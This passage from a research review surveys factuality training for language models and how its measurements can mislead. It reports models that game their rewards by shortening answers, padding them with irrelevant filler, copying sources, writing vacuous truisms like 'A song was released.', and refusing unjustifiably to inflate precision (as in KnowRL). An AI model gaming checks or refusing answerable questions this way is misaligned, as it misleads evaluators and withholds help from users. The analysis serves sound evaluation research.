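Rewarding an average such as precision can still lead to shorter answers. In *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-14B with an average of estimated truthfulness as the only factual reward. They also used smaller rewards for general quality and format, and a penalty for excessive length. On LongWiki, a set of questions based on Wikipedia pages, precision rose from 43.5% to 72.4%, while recall at K = 32 fell from 66.1% to 36.9%. On LongFact, precision rose from 68.5% to 79.3%, and recall at K = 64 rose slightly, from 61.4% to 63.3%.

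The same trained model therefore left out many facts on one set of questions but not on the other. The original model made more mistakes on LongWiki, so deleting claims could raise the score more there. This plausibly explains the difference, but the study doesn't test it.

Preventing a model from gaining precision by writing less can make its answers worse in other ways. Before using GRPO, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned their model on the most precise of ten draft answers to each question. The number of supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5, although the drafting prompt, which asked for careful reasoning, may have contributed. They then trained the model further on pairs of answers, teaching it to prefer the more precise one. To stop it from simply learning to write less, they used only pairs whose lengths differed by no more than 10%. Supported claims recovered to 25.7 and precision reached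 67.8%, but the win rate, as judged by GPT-4o, fell from 51.0% to 37.8%, apparently because other qualities of the answers had suffered.

An all-or-nothing reward does not have to shorten answers if the checker is more lenient. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025) gave an answer a reward of 1 if a verifier found no contradiction between it and a set of retrieved web pages, and 0 otherwise. Training Qwen3-8B this way reduced the share of incorrect claims in long answers by 39.3%, while the number of correct claims stayed almost the same.

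This reward differs from G in how it treats claims that the retrieved pages don't mention. It doesn't penalize them, whereas the judge in *From Refuse to Richness* fails any factual sentence without clear support. The model can therefore keep true details that the search misses, but it can also keep false ones.

A refusal would get the maximum reward because it contains nothing to contradict, so the reward alone cannot explain why the model kept answering. Chen, Asai and colleagues credit the KL term with preserving correct answers from the original model. They also stopped training if performance on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%. The result shows that this reward need not lead a model to stop answering if training keeps it close to a model that already gives full answers. More training or a weaker KL term might change the outcome.

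### How much depends on the judge

Whether extra detail makes answers worse depends on who judges them. Li and colleagues also trained a model with FActScore as the reward. Adding a term for the number of claims raised the win rate over the starting model on LongFact from 29.6% to 70.3%. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, adding a detail reward to precision lowered the win rate from 43.5% to 36.9%.

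The two experiments differ in their starting models and in their instructions to the judges. In the experiment where detail hurt, GPT-4o compared how well the answers followed the user's instructions. In the one where detail helped, GPT-4.1 ranked answers on factuality and comprehensiveness, and the second criterion directly favours longer answers.

GPT-4.1 also seems to have weighted comprehensiveness much more than accuracy. Li and colleagues trained one version of Qwen2.5-14B only to cover and correctly state the facts on a checklist. Its precision on LongFact was slightly lower than the original model's (67.2% against 68.5%), but it won 95.0% of comparisons. The version trained only for truthfulness had a precision of 79.3% and won 36.8%. A win rate can therefore show that a precise answer has become less useful, but a high win rate is weak evidence that an answer is accurate or that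 its extra facts are worth reading.

Judges that label individual sentences and rubric points also disagree. For the original Qwen model's biographies written with a reference text, Wang and colleagues report coverage of 0.82 with Gemini as the judge and 0.36 with GPT-OSS. The average, 0.59, is far from both scores. Necessity is also hard to judge. Ryu and colleagues compared their training judge's decisions with the majority view of three leading models and found a correlation of only 0.53 on which sentences were necessary, against 0.70 on factual correctness.

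Chen and colleagues did not have people check the trained models' answers, citing an estimated cost of $4 per answer. They used VeriScore for both training and testing, which also risks teaching a model the checker's tendencies. They reduced this risk by using different language models inside VeriScore at the two stages, but both versions use the same rules for what counts as a claim, and neither measures whether a claim is worth making.

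The trained models are also small, with 3 to 14 billion parameters in most of these experiments and up to 32 billion in Li and colleagues' work. A larger model has learned more facts that are both informative and safe to state, so it might raise its precision without resorting to general statements. It might also be better at finding whatever the judge misses.

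## An independent reproduction of five factuality training methods

Most of these training results come from the teams that designed the rewards, and each team chose its own models, questions and scores. Amatya and colleagues rebuilt five published methods in their original settings. They then used each method to train the same model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and tested the resulting models with the same questions and scoring software. They could not fully reproduce any of the methods' results, and almost none of the methods beat the model without this training.

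Three of the methods score the claims in long answers. FLAME trains a model to prefer the more precise of two answers to a factual question. *FactAlign* labels whole answers and single sentences as good or bad instead of pairing them. Chen and colleagues' method, which Amatya and colleagues call FactGRPO, rewards precision and relevance.

The other two methods train on short questions with known answers. *KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) rewards correct answers and gives partial credit for accurate reasoning. *FAITH* (Dong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a note to each question estimating whether the model knows the answer, and uses the same estimate in the reward.

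### Each method in its original setting

The table compares published results with Amatya and colleagues' own. Gains are in percentage points.

| Method | Measure | Published | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Gain in biography FActScore over ordinary preference training | +5.6 | +2.6 |
| FLAME | Win rate against ordinary preference training | 51.2% | 37.7% |
| FactAlign | Gain in F1@100 after retraining | +24.8 | −2.6 |
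| KnowRL | Accuracy on attempted questions, released model | 1.92% → 4.56% | 2.00% → 5.71% |
| FactGRPO | Biography precision | 25.9% → 47.1% | 35.8% → 36.9% |
| FAITH | Average gain in precision from reinforcement learning | +1.2 | +0.3 |

Some of these failures are weak evidence against the methods. Amatya and colleagues retrained FactAlign without the general-purpose examples used in the original training, and the original also lost its gain when those examples were removed. The model that FactAlign's developers released beat its starting model by 2.7 points. For FactGRPO, the team ran 400 training steps, about 11% of the published number.

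### Results on one base model

For long answers, the common benchmark uses biographies and general fact-seeking instructions, scored with VeriScore. Amatya and colleagues also had a language model label each claim as relevant or irrelevant to the prompt, and recalculated the scores without the irrelevant claims. The table gives the results for 490 biographies.

| Model | Claims | Supported claims | Precision | Precision, filtered | F1@20, filtered |
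|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 27.6 | 12.0 | 0.351 | 0.283 | 0.325 |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 0.338 | 0.294 | 0.324 |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 0.343 | 0.284 | 0.326 |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 0.281 | 0.237 | 0.291 |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 10.1 | 0.342 | 0.301 | 0.342 |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | **0.374** | **0.372** | 0.036 |

FAITH had the highest precision, but it averaged only 0.4 supported claims per biography. Its answers averaged three words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. After filtering, its lead in precision over the untrained model was statistically significant. F1@20 gives such short answers a low score because it also measures recall against a target of 20 supported claims, so an answer with one supported claim has a recall of 0.05.

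Amatya and colleagues attribute FAITH's short answers partly to its reward, which can credit an incomplete answer if its words appear in the reference answer. But their measurements suggest that the answers became short before reinforcement learning, when FAITH trained the model on short reference answers. Its biographies already averaged three words after that stage, and reinforcement learning did not change their length. FAITH therefore clearly shows that a precision score can favour nearly empty answers, but it is a poor example of a model learning to exploit a reward.

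The only other significant gain was in FactGRPO's filtered F1@20, which was 0.017 higher than the untrained model's. No trained model improved significantly on the general instructions, where the highest precision was FactGRPO's 0.624, compared with 0.618 without training.

### Supported but irrelevant claims

Amatya and colleagues call a claim "filler" if the evidence supports it but it doesn't address the prompt. The models that wrote long answers included filler in 178 to 223 of the 490 biographies. Filtering out irrelevant claims lowered these models' precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on general instructions.

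Filler often appeared when a model lacked information about the person. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, a FactGRPO model replied that it might have no information about him. It then explained that garden designers consider climate and soil type, and named some famous designers. The precision part of the reward gave this answer 0.93 out of 1. When the question was about the humorist Shaolin, an answer that described the Shaolin Temple in China got 0.84. The relevance part gave both answers zero, but it adds at most 0.1 to the reward, so changing the subject lowers the reward only slightly.

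These examples confirm that the reward can favour filler, and FactGRPO's average reward rose with the number of filler claims in an answer. But they don't show that training made the model write more filler, and after a tenth of the published training it was using filler about as often as before. Filler appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the bottom of the range. The filter removed an average of 1.1 supported claims per biography from FactGRPO's output and 1.4 from the untrained model's. On general instructions, it removed more from FactGRPO's answers (4.4) than from the untrained model's (4.0).

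To check the labels, two of the study's authors independently judged 300 claims without seeing the automatic verdicts. The table shows how often they confirmed each verdict, counting only claims on which they agreed with each other.

| Automatic verdict | Confirmed by both people |
|---|---|
| Supported by web search | 97% |
| Not supported by web search | 65% |
| Relevant | 99% |
| Irrelevant | 55% |

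The filter was therefore wrong about nearly half of the claims it removed. The instructions told both people to choose "irrelevant" when unsure, so a more neutral rule might have made the filter look worse. Amatya and colleagues conclude that the drops in precision are upper bounds. This is probably right, but some of the wrongly removed claims may have been unsupported, and restoring those would lower the filtered precision further.

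A relevance filter also keeps most trivial claims. Under the audit's rules, any fact about a person's life, career or legacy is relevant to a biography, however obvious. The filter kept two nearly identical claims that Jessie Mae Brown Beavers was a community leader, and VeriScore counted both as supported. VeriScore also counted bare song titles, such as "Come to Jesus", as supported claims in a biography of the singer Mindy Smith. In the audit, both people judged that 24 of the 300 items were not claims.

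### Refusals and answers without claims

KnowRL's gain on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions with short answers, did reproduce. But Ren and colleagues calculated accuracy only on the questions the model tried to answer. The table breaks down the results of Amatya and colleagues' test of the released model on 500 questions. The numbers of refusals and wrong answers are calculated from the published percentages.

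| | Original model | After KnowRL |
|---|---|---|
| Refused | 51 | 465 |
| Correct | 9 | 2 |
| Wrong | 440 | 33 |
| Accuracy on attempted questions | 2.00% | 5.71% |
| Accuracy on all questions | 1.8% | 0.4% |

The score nearly tripled while the number of correct answers fell from nine to two. Someone who considers a wrong answer much worse than a refusal might still prefer the trained model, which made 407 fewer mistakes. Ren and colleagues defend refusal on these grounds, as a sign that the model has learned the limits of its knowledge. In one of their experiments, penalizing refusals instead of rewarding them raised the share of wrong answers on SimpleQA from 58% to 79% without producing more correct ones. Accuracy on attempted questions doesn't show how often a model refuses, so it needs to be reported beside the refusal rate, as it is in Ren and colleagues' more detailed results.

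The reward also strongly encourages refusal. A correct answer earns 2, a wrong one −1 and a refusal 1. Leaving aside the partial credit for reasoning, an answer that is correct with probability p has an expected reward of 3p − 1, which exceeds 1 only if p is above 2/3. In four of Amatya and colleagues' training runs, the model ended up refusing at least 97% of the training questions. In a fifth run, with the paper's learning rate and an initial round of supervised training, refusals stayed near 0.2%. The incentive was the same in all five runs, so whether the model learned to refuse so often depended on the training settings.

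FLAME had a milder form of the same effect on the common benchmark. It raised accuracy on attempted SimpleQA questions from 18.1% for the untrained model to 21.5%, but the trained model refused more often, and accuracy on all questions fell slightly, from 3.4% to 3.2%.

For long answers, evaluators have to decide what precision to give an answer with no claims, since 0/0 is undefined. Amatya and colleagues count it as zero, which gives FAITH a precision of 0.101 on the general instructions. Leaving out the empty answers would raise this to 0.781, above the other models' range of 0.58 to 0.62, but the figure would be based on only about 32 of the 248 answers.

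Leaving them out is not unusual. FActScore excludes refusals, and *It's All Training* (2026) describes a related rule for comparing two models. If either model's answer about a subject has no supported or contradicted facts, the comparison drops that subject. This rule excludes empty answers, but also answers in which every fact is too vague or obscure to check against the source. A vague answer could therefore remove from the comparison a subject the model has learned nothing about. The same study reports the average number of facts per answer, which would reveal a model that often answered this way.

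### How the recall budget and the evidence change the scores

F1@K penalizes FAITH's short answers, but the size of the penalty depends on K, the number of supported claims needed for full recall. Amatya and colleagues scored the same biographies with K set to the median number of claims in each of five pools of models.

| Pool that sets K | K | Untrained | FactGRPO | FAITH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
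| 12 models, including five FAITH variants | 5 | 0.442 | 0.464 | 0.164 |
| 10 models | 14 | 0.398 | 0.430 | 0.068 |
| 9 models | 20 | 0.371 | 0.399 | 0.049 |
| 6 models | 23 | 0.357 | 0.382 | 0.043 |
| 1 model | 29 | 0.331 | 0.347 | 0.034 |

Adding several models that barely answer lowers the median, which makes barely answering look less bad. The untrained model's score changes by 0.11 between the smallest and largest K, more than six times FactGRPO's significant gain. That gain also stopped being significant when Amatya and colleagues added a new FactGRPO run to the pool, which raised K from 20 to 23.

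However, the models rank in the same order on biographies at all five values of K, so within one study the choice of K matters mainly for small differences such as FactGRPO's gain. Chen and colleagues call K a "semi-arbitrary constant" and instead report the number of supported claims. This removes the dependence on the pool, but readers must then decide how many claims are enough.

Changing the evidence source had a larger effect. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, the untrained model's precision fell from 0.351 to 0.140. The ranking also changed. FactGRPO moved from slightly below the untrained model to significantly above it, and FLAME also moved ahead of it. Part of the drop in precision may come from the search method, which matched keywords in 25-word passages and could easily have missed support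 elsewhere in an article.

Even repeating the same procedure gives somewhat different results. Two scoring runs extracted identical lists of claims from fewer than half of the answers. On TruthfulQA, a set of short questions about common misconceptions, replacing GPT-4o with another judge changed up to a third of the verdicts. Some effects of training were large enough to appear with either judge. FactGRPO and FAITH were both far less accurate on TruthfulQA than the untrained model. With GPT-4o as the judge, their accuracies were 23.1% and 17.0%, compared with 41.6% for the untrained model.

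### How far the negative results go

The common benchmark tests one model with eight billion parameters. Amatya and colleagues trained adapters, which are small sets of added weights, instead of updating the whole model, and they trained with each method only once. Their significance tests account for differences between prompts but not for random variation between training runs. They also had to replace some missing components. For example, FLAME is supposed to train a model on its own answers, but in the benchmark some of the answers came from an older and much larger model.

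The long-answer tests are also arguably unfair to the two short-answer methods. Amatya and colleagues argue that biographies are within FAITH's scope because its developers, Dong and colleagues, present it as a general way to improve factuality. But Dong and colleagues define their task as producing a short answer to a factual question, and all four of their test sets consist of such questions. FAITH's three-word biographies are therefore better evidence about precision scores than about how well FAITH does its intended task.

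The main limit of the FactGRPO reproduction is the amount of training. Chen and colleagues used 40 high-end processors and updated the whole model, while the reproduction used two or three processors and stopped after 400 steps. Its average reward rose only from 0.704 to 0.718. Amatya and colleagues acknowledge that the result applies to a tenth of the published training, not to the method itself. They also list the released code's zero weight on detail as a departure from the paper, but Chen and colleagues' main model also used that setting.

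## What models learn when support by source documents is the reward

Evaluators measure factual precision by checking claims against the web or an encyclopedia. But many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, answering from a few passages that a search program has just retrieved, and their developers often measure faithfulness instead. A sentence is faithful if the supplied passages support it, whether or not it is true. If a passage wrongly gives 1559 as the year Mary I died, an answer that repeats 1559 is faithful and one that gives the correct year is not.

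A model rewarded for support by source documents can also score well by copying from them. A sentence copied word for word from a passage is almost certain to pass, even if it doesn't answer the question. Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, tested this on their own benchmark, ALCE, where answers must cite retrieved passages. When they submitted the first two sentences of the top search result as the answer, the citations fully supported 98.7% of sentences, compared with 73.6% for ChatGPT. But ALCE also scores correctness separately, and on that measure the copied text contained only 18.9% of the expected short answers, compared with 40.4% for ChatGPT.

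### Copying in summaries and search engines

Researchers noticed the problem earlier in summarization. *FEQA* (2020) reports that summaries built from a document's own sentences are largely faithful, and that errors become more common as models rephrase more. A new method can therefore look more faithful just because it copies more.

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2021), in *Faithful or Extractive?*, built a control for this. They split the training examples for a headline-writing task into four groups by how much each headline copied from its article, and trained a model on each group. Annotators then judged 200 headlines from each model. The model that copied least took 50% of its words from the article and scored 72% for faithfulness, while the one that copied most took 87% and scored 89%. Together, the four models' results show how much faithfulness to expect at a given level of copying.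 The last column below interpolates between their published scores.

| System | Words taken from the article | Faithfulness | Control with equal copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary model | 76.1% | 83.3% | 87.1% |
| Loss Truncation | 79.6% | 87.2% | 87.8% |
| DAE | 78.2% | 86.3% | 87.5% |
| Ladhak and colleagues' selector | 64.6% | 84.2% | 81.7% |

Loss Truncation and DAE are training methods that other researchers designed to improve faithfulness. Both beat the ordinary model but not the control, so extra copying could account for their gains here. DAE did beat the control on a second dataset, of how-to articles. The selector takes one headline from each of the four models and keeps the least copied one that a trained checker accepts. Its result suggests that a system can become more faithful without copying more.

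Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, found signs of the same trade-off in commercial products. They sent 1,450 queries, ranging from old Google searches to Oxford essay questions, to four search engines that write answers with citations. Thirty-four annotators rated how helpful and informative each answer seemed, then checked its citations. On average, citations fully supported only 51.5% of the sentences. Citation precision, the share of citations that support their sentence, averaged 74.5%. The table reports similarity as BLEU, a measure of shared wording between an answer and the supporting text.

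| Search engine | Citation precision | Perceived utility (out of 5) | Similarity to sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 89.5% | 4.34 | 44.1 |
| perplexity.ai | 72.7% | 4.56 | 22.3 |
| NeevaAI | 72.0% | 4.48 | 30.0 |
| YouChat | 63.6% | 4.62 | 28.6 |

Precision had a correlation of −0.96 with perceived utility and 0.80 with similarity. Liu and colleagues suggest that copying raises precision and makes answers less useful. For example, when asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat copied accurate but irrelevant statements about biological evolution.

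This is weak evidence because it covers only four engines. The link between similarity and precision depends entirely on Bing Chat. Among the other three, perplexity.ai had the least similar text and the highest precision. Annotators also rated usefulness before checking any sources, so a confident answer with no support could get a high rating. YouChat had the highest usefulness rating, although its citations fully supported 11.1% of its statements.

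An early training experiment had a more encouraging result. In *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023) trained a model to write one-sentence news summaries, rewarding it when another model judged that the article entailed the summary. The share of summaries that passed this check rose from 64% to 95%, and their average length fell from 21.7 to 17.7 words. The trained model copied little more text verbatim than before. Human raters found its summaries more faithful (57% against 27%) and also better at capturing what mattered (78% against 62%).

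Much of the improvement came from saying less. Roit and colleagues examined 60 summaries whose verdict changed during training, nearly always from fail to pass. In 27 of them the model had dropped a detail, and in 13 it had replaced one with something broader, such as saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of that they had landed in Florida. The entailment argument predicts these weaker claims, but they may be an improvement in a one-sentence summary. The smallest model cut too much, and its summaries became half as long as the reference summaries.

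### Copied, authored and vacuous sentences

*Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) studied the incentive in longer answers. Its starting reward, R, is the share of an answer's sentences that the passages support. A sentence counts as supported if a checking model estimates the probability of support at 0.5 or above.

They call a sentence copied if at least half of its words are in runs of five or more words that also appear in the passages, and authored otherwise. A sentence is vacuous if it passes the support check when the checker is given the question instead of the passages. A grounded sentence is authored, supported by the passages, and not vacuous.

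Suppose the question is "When was the song released?" and the answer begins "The song was released." The question already implies this, so the checker accepts the sentence without seeing any passage, and the sentence counts as vacuous. The checker should not accept "The song was released in March 1975" from the question alone, because the question has no date, so that sentence needs support from the passages. Unlike the CORE filter, this test doesn't require a list of obvious facts, but it is designed to detect only what the question implies. Whether it catches "The song has a melody" depends on how much general knowledge the checker applies.

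Let ρ be the share of an answer's sentences that are copied, and let s_c and s_a be the shares of copied and authored sentences that pass. Then

R = ρ·s_c + (1 − ρ)·s_a = s_a + ρ(s_c − s_a)

If copied sentences pass more often than authored ones, each additional copied sentence raises the expected reward. On ASQA, a set of ambiguous factual questions, 95.8% of the copied sentences from an untrained Qwen3.5-9B model passed, compared with 84.7% of the authored ones. At those rates, the expected reward is 89.1% for an answer with 40% copied sentences and 95.8% for one that is entirely copied, even though the model's own writing is no more reliable.

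The gap at least partly reflects a real difference in faithfulness. In 131,087 sentences that people had labelled for another dataset, RAGTruth, 1.9% of the copied sentences contained errors, against 12.2% of the authored ones. But when a copied sentence passes the checker, that is evidence about the source text rather than about the model's ability to write a reliable sentence of its own.

### How each penalty moved the problem

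Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B to raise R in several ways. They prompted it to answer in its own words, and to say so if the passages did not contain the answer. In the table, "vacuous" is the share of supported authored sentences that are vacuous, and exact match is the share of ASQA's expected short answers that appear in the text. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses pairs of answers to train a model to prefer the one with the higher reward.

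| Training | Reward | Exact match | Words per answer | Copied words | Refusals | Vacuous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1 | 45.5% | 73.5 | 38.8% | 6.1% | 21.5% |
| GRPO, no penalty | 98.9 | 27.6% | 13.7 | 72.8% | 0.0% | 18.1% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 92.3 | 41.8% | 60.0 | 39.2% | 14.7% | 28.5% |
| GRPO with KL and copy penalties | 92.0 | 20.2% | 36.9 | 11.8% | 64.5% | 67.4% |
| DPO | 94.6 | 41.8% | 55.7 | 53.4% | 1.7% | 16.9% |
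| DPO, pairs with equal copying | 90.4 | 43.8% | 59.7 | 44.9% | 6.1% | 21.5% |

Without a penalty, the reward rose from 87.1 to 98.9 while answers shrank from 74 words to 14 and exact match fell from 45.5% to 27.6%. By the end, 81% of the answers contained no authored sentences.

By contrast, the same training made Llama-3.1-8B almost stop copying. Its most frequent sentences became "A film was made." and "A song was released." Its reward reached 99.8, while exact match fell from 35.2% to 0.5%. This is the clearest case of a model learning to write trivially true sentences from a reward alone. The models that Jiang and colleagues tuned had learned this style from examples, and rewards for factual precision had produced irrelevant filler more clearly than truisms.

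Adding a KL penalty held Qwen's copying steady. But the model refused more than twice as often, and its answers became shorter and emptier.

The copy penalty subtracts λ times the share of copied words from the reward. Pham and colleagues set λ to the gap between s_c and s_a, about 0.07 for this model, so that copying would no longer increase the reward on average. Copying fell sharply, but vacuous sentences rose to 67.4% and refusals to 64.5%. These two categories probably overlap, because a sentence such as "The passages do not contain the answer to this question" can count as vacuous.

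GRPO's scaling may explain why such a small penalty had such a large effect. The version used here divides the differences in reward by their spread. If all the answers to a question are fully supported, only the copy penalty separates them, and an answer that copies nothing gets the highest reward. A refusal copies almost nothing, and the checker must have accepted most refusals for the average reward to stay at 92.0. Across all the models and question sets, 47.2% of the refusals after this training were unjustified, because the passages answered the question at least in part.

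DPO increased copying even when the two answers in each pair contained almost equal amounts of copied text. One likely reason is that the checker also favours authored sentences that stay close to a passage's wording, so training the model to prefer better-supported answers still teaches it to stay close to the source.

The collapse to 14 words happened only without a KL penalty, which is a standard part of this kind of training. With the penalty, the damage was much smaller and varied by model. Averaged over five question sets, Llama-3.1-8B's answers stayed at about 50 words, and its copying rose by three percentage points. The extreme results show the effect of the reward without that constraint, but they predict poorly what would happen in ordinary training runs.

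### Giving credit to single sentences

GRPO is part of the problem because it gives every word in an answer the same advantage, the number that determines how strongly training reinforces that word. Training therefore makes copied or vacuous sentences more likely when they appear in high-scoring answers, and grounded sentences less likely when they appear in low-scoring ones. In samples from the untrained models, GRPO would have reinforced 75.5% of grounded sentences, 72.0% of copied ones and 58.8% of vacuous ones, excluding answers whose reward equalled their group's average.

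The proposed fix, Authored-Sentence Credit (ASC), scores each sentence in three steps. A copied sentence gets zero. An authored sentence gets zero if the question alone supports it. Any other sentence gets a credit that depends on p, the checker's probability that the passages support it:

credit = 1 − ln(p)/ln(0.5) if p is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise

A sentence with p = 0.6 gets a credit of 0.26, one with p = 0.9 gets 0.85, and one with p = 1 gets 1. ASC then pools the sentences from all the sampled answers to a question and calculates each sentence's advantage by subtracting the pool's mean credit from the sentence's credit and dividing by the standard deviation.

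In this example, two answers have three sentences each, and the checker assigns full confidence to every supported sentence. All three sentences in the first answer are supported, so R is 1, but one is copied and another is vacuous. The second answer has two supported sentences and one unsupported sentence, so R is 2/3.

| Sentence | ASC credit | Advantage under GRPO | Advantage under ASC |
|---|---|---|---|
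| Answer 1, grounded | 1 | +1 | +1 |
| Answer 1, copied | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Answer 1, vacuous | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Answer 2, grounded | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Answer 2, grounded | 1 | −1 | +1 |
| Answer 2, unsupported | 0 | −1 | −1 |

A sentence that fails any test always has the lowest advantage in its group, and that advantage is negative whenever another sentence in the group earns credit. Training therefore never directly reinforces the failing sentence. The same is true of a refusal that the checker finds vacuous or unsupported.

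### Results of sentence credit

Pham and colleagues trained four models with three to nine billion parameters and tested them on five question sets, three of which were not used in training. A separate language model, Gemma-4-31B, judged whether the passages supported each authored sentence. The table gives Qwen3.5-9B's averages over the five sets. "Sentence reward" also compares single sentences, but it credits any supported sentence, even if it is copied or vacuous.

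| Training | Errors in authored sentences | Supported authored sentences per answer | Copied words | Vacuous | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 2.2 | 28.1% | 27.9% | 4.9% |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 3.9% | 2.0 | 27.2% | 32.2% | 23.3% |
| Copy penalty added | 0.9% | 1.2 | 6.2% | 82.3% | 79.7% |
| Sentence reward | 3.1% | 2.2 | 30.9% | 25.7% | 11.8% |
| ASC | 2.9% | 3.0 | 22.2% | 13.3% | 0.2% |

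The copy penalty gave the lowest error rate because the model had nearly stopped answering. Across the 20 combinations of model and question set, ASC lowered the error rate of authored sentences by a median of 38%, compared with 31 to 36% for the three other methods. The methods differed mainly in how much the models still wrote, and ASC raised the number of supported authored sentences by a median of 46%.

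The two tests appear to prevent different problems. Removing the copy test from Qwen3.5-9B's training raised copying to 33.3%, above the untrained model's level. Removing the vacuity test raised the vacuous share from 13.3% to 19.1% and doubled the error rate on ExpertQA, a set of questions written by specialists, to 7.5%.

The gain for readers is smaller than 46% suggests. ASC replaces copied sentences with ones the model writes itself, which raises the count even if the information stays the same. On the three question sets with reference answers, coverage of the reference's key points rose only from 45.0% to 46.8%. Two language models that compared whole answers preferred ASC's to the untrained model's about half the time (51.0% and 49.1%). They rated every other trained model's answers below the untrained model's, although all those training methods had raised the reward. Human annotators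 preferred ASC's answer in 22 of 75 pairs and the untrained model's in 12, a difference too small to rule out chance.

Human raters also found fewer errors after ASC, though the drop was smaller than when Gemma judged the answers. The raters checked one sentence from each answer in 250 pairs by Llama-3.1-8B, and found 33.2% unsupported before ASC and 24.8% after, a relative fall of 25%. With Gemma as the judge, the fall was 38% for the same model and question set.

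### What sentence credit misses

ASC does not test whether a sentence is relevant. A model trained with ASC was asked for the tax rate on lottery winnings in California. It correctly answered that the state doesn't tax winnings from its own lottery, then described federal withholding, and ended by saying that winners can choose to receive a jackpot over 30 years. The last statement is authored and supported, but has nothing to do with tax. ASC doesn't test for repetition either, so several paraphrases of one supported fact could each earn credit.

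The copy test detects only matching words, so a close paraphrase counts as authored. Pham and colleagues checked for such near-copies and found fewer after ASC than before in 17 of the 20 combinations. A model trained for longer might still learn to reword passages just enough to pass the test.

ASC also discourages justified refusals. Before training, the models mostly refused when the passages lacked the answer, but after ASC training they answered most of those questions. In 181 such cases, the judge gave the trained models' answers a win rate of only 32.3% against the refusals.

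Long, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations*, treat copying as the goal. They trained models to quote more, arguing that in fields such as medicine, quoted text is its own evidence. With only 365 training examples, their version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 92.6% on FaithEval, against 68.1% for the best rival method. FaithEval's passages contain deliberately false information, and the expected answer follows the passage. This result is stronger evidence than a higher support score would be, because the test grades the final answer rather than the share of supported sentences. The test still rewards a model for repeating a false passage, which is useful only if the user trusts the sources. Quotation is better suited to checking a drug label's exact wording than to answering a question that no single passage covers.

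In all these training experiments, the model did not choose its passages. A model that runs its own searches can also raise its faithfulness score by changing the evidence. *MedAgent-R1* (2026) describes two ways to do this: retrieving so much that support is easy to find, or so little that there is hardly anything to be faithful to. Its reward for medical questions therefore penalizes each search, but also penalizes not searching at all, and it credits a correct answer only if the answer also meets a faithfulness threshold.

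## How much content is lost when claims are removed to guarantee accuracy

Lost content is easier to measure with filtering than with training, because training changes what a model writes in the first place. A filter deletes the claims it scores as least reliable from the model's full answer, and an evaluator can compare the two versions. Some filters also come with a statistical guarantee about the remaining claims, so researchers can plot how much content is lost with each increase in accuracy.

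### How conformal factuality works

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, introduced a filter called conformal factuality. It builds on conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses labelled examples to work out how cautious a system must be to reach a chosen success rate. The user picks a tolerated error rate α, such as 0.1 for a target of 90%. The method then has six steps:

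1. The model answers n calibration questions, and a program splits each answer into claims.
2. Each claim gets a confidence score. In the main version, GPT-4 writes five more answers to the same question, and the score is the number of them that contain the claim.
3. People label every claim as true or false.
4. For each question, the program finds the lowest threshold that removes all the false claims. This lies just above the score of the highest-scoring false claim.
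5. The program sorts these n thresholds from lowest to highest and picks the one in position ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up.
6. For a new question, it deletes every claim that scores below the chosen threshold, and the model merges the rest into a text.

The result is a guarantee about the whole answer:

P(every remaining claim is true) ≥ 1 − α

The proof is short. If the new question comes from the same source as the n calibration questions, the threshold it needs is equally likely to fall in any of the n + 1 positions among the calibration thresholds. So the chosen threshold is high enough with probability at least ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉/(n + 1), which is never below 1 − α.

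Suppose nine calibration questions need thresholds of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.95. For a target of 80%, the program uses the eighth, 0.7. For 90% it uses the ninth, 0.95, so one confident mistake in the calibration data can cause the program to remove many true claims from later answers. For 95% it would need a tenth threshold, which doesn't exist, so it deletes every claim.

The guarantee holds on average across questions. In *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) found that filtered biographies of obscure people were correct less often than the target, while those of popular people did better.

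### Why an empty answer meets the guarantee

If the filter deletes every claim, no false claim remains, so the answer counts as a success. The proof needs this convention. Some answers contain only false claims, and the method can cover them only if a high enough threshold always gives a safe output. With N as the probability that at least one claim remains,

P(guarantee met) = (1 − N) + N × P(all remaining claims true | at least one remains)

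A filter that returned nothing for 90% of questions and left an error in half of the rest would still meet a 95% accuracy target.

Mohri and Hashimoto's own results were much better. They hand-labelled GPT-4's answers to 50 prompts from each of three datasets. On biographies, the share of answers without a false claim rose from roughly 25% to 80% while the filter kept about half of the claims. Most biographies lost around half of their content, so the filter was not just blanking the difficult ones. On questions from Google searches, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim by about 15 points, and on mathematics problems, removing a tenth raised it by about as much.

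In one example, the filtered biography of the journalist Michael Valpy omits his date and place of birth and his award nominations, but keeps the claims that he covered national and international news and has taught at several universities. A score that counts how often a claim recurs is probably higher for such general statements, because they appear in most versions of an answer.

### What happens at stricter targets

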